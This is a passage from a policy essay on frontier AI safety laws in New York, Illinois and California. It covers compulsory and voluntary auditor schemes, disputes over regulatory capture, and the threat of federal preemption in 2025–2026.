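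The same department has already expanded one set of technical rules. In 2017 it introduced cybersecurity requirements for banks, insurers and other financial companies. In 2023 it added duties, including independent audits for the largest firms and a requirement to report ransom payments within 24 hours. Attacks had become worse in the meantime, and the new duties made the rules stricter without extending them beyond cybersecurity. Still, the expansion suggests that the department will use a rulemaking power once it has one.

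New York did not give its office two of the division's powers. The statute sets the compute and revenue thresholds, and the office may only recommend changes to them in its annual report, which begins in 2028. The Attorney General, not the office, sues over safety violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act brings back the dedicated staff and industry funding that critics associated with mission creep and capture, but it does not let the office change its own jurisdiction.

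### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to check whether they have complied. New York's bill once contained such a requirement, but legislators removed it before passage.

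The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits, the same date as in the July 2024 text of SB 1047. Developers will send summaries of internal risks to one agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and will report incidents within 72 hours to that agency and the Attorney General. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, developers must also file disclosure statements, as in New York.

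Because developers write their own frameworks, the auditor mainly has to check whether a company kept its promises rather than whether they were sufficient. That suits the present state of the science, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two related bills on AI auditors on the same day. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as something close to Ball's private governance. According to a summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the Attorney General designate private organizations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

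Legislators removed that presumption and then proposed a public body. For part of 2026, the bill would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written both minimum standards for compliance and more advanced safety standards. One version of the bill let it charge fees and adopt regulations. The commission would have been closer to the Frontier Model Division than anything California had considered since 2024, but legislators again removed the dedicated body and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency.

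The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring one is voluntary. A verifier can take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed the recognized standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore get much less legal protection than Ball had proposed, so they have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

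The companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI systems' compliance with state law to register with the Government Operations Agency from January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Applicants must submit their procedures and qualifications but do not have to pass an examination. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for misconduct after notice and a chance to fix the problem. It can also adopt further standards of competence and independence, and if it used this power ambitiously, registration could become a form of licensing.

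Even the fees might keep some auditors out. The law limits them to the reasonable cost of running the programme, which the Government Operations Agency estimated at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which considered an earlier version of the bill. If fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. That would be a negligible expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a three-person university group.

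### What free-market critics said of the new laws

The critics had been united against SB 1047 but split over SB 53. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Ball credited SB 53's drafters with respect for technical reality and some restraint. His main complaints about the division do not apply to SB 53, because no official can change its thresholds and no office has to devise safety standards.

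Collin McCune, who runs government affairs for Andreessen Horowitz, was less satisfied. He acknowledged that the act had some thoughtful provisions for startups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop the technology. Critics made the same objection to model-based regulation in 2024, and removing the proposed office could not address it.

New York's law met more organized resistance. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, in his run for Congress. The fund also argued for a single national framework that would preempt state laws. The episode suggests that companies with money to spend on regulatory capture may find elected politicians a better target than the officials of a small office.

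Lawyers have described the spread of these laws both as an "emerging patchwork" (Levi and colleagues) and as a common state-level model (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both descriptions are partly right. A developer would have to report a serious incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, so it would probably write one report by the shortest deadline and send it to all three. Compliance costs would rise much faster if New York's office or a fourth state began to require different tests.

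### The evidence so far

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to have a record, and most of that record is confidential under the law. The first official public count of incidents will be in the Office of Emergency Services' first summary, due in January 2027. The Department of Technology's first advice on thresholds is also due then.

One dispute has tested the duty to follow a published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. Anthropic had found similar ambiguities in its own policy. When a law holds companies to their own promises, the state does not have to write standards, but the Attorney General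 must still interpret documents whose writers did not expect to defend them in court.

Legislators have contributed more to mission creep than officials have. AB 1405 and SB 813 apply to AI systems generally, so the Government Operations Agency will deal with auditors who may be checking a hiring tool or a lending model. That scope is much wider than catastrophic risk, but elected members voted for it openly, as they did when they gave California's privacy agency its register of data brokers.

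An earlier version of AB 1405 would have opened the register in 2027. The final version gives the agency until 2029, perhaps because its capacity is limited. Illinois will have required audits for a year by then.

AB 1405 also contains the best evidence of influence by an interest group, in this case accountants rather than the AI industry. Late amendments let licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and sent complaints about them to the California Board of Accountancy. An innocent explanation is that accountants already answer to a regulator and duplicate rules waste money. But the amendments fit Stigler's theory of regulation, because they gave an established occupation easier terms than its new competitors. The final version also dropped a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months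 after auditing it. They now have to wait only until their part in the audit is over.

### Federal displacement in late 2026

Congress has considered displacing state AI laws but has not done so. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to discourage the states himself. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States that did not comply also risked losing federal broadband money, Government Technology reported. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order. Illinois and California passed their own laws in 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney presented SB 813 as a response to a federal government "unable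 or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office.

By early October 2026, Congress had neither overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois nor enacted the single national rule that Ball and Rozenshtein had proposed more than two years earlier. The three states still faced the threat of lawsuits and lost funding.

The state laws leave room for a federal standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A developer could then declare its intent to follow the federal standard and would comply with the state's rule by meeting it. New York's office has the same option, but developers there would also have to send it copies of their federal incident reports. California's Department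 of Technology must also recommend matching any federal definition that fits the act's purposes. These provisions would not satisfy someone who wants states to stop regulating AI, but they would let Congress replace much of the reporting system without a dispute over preemption.

State legislators have meanwhile accepted the case for uniform rules within their own states. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserved AI regulation to the state.
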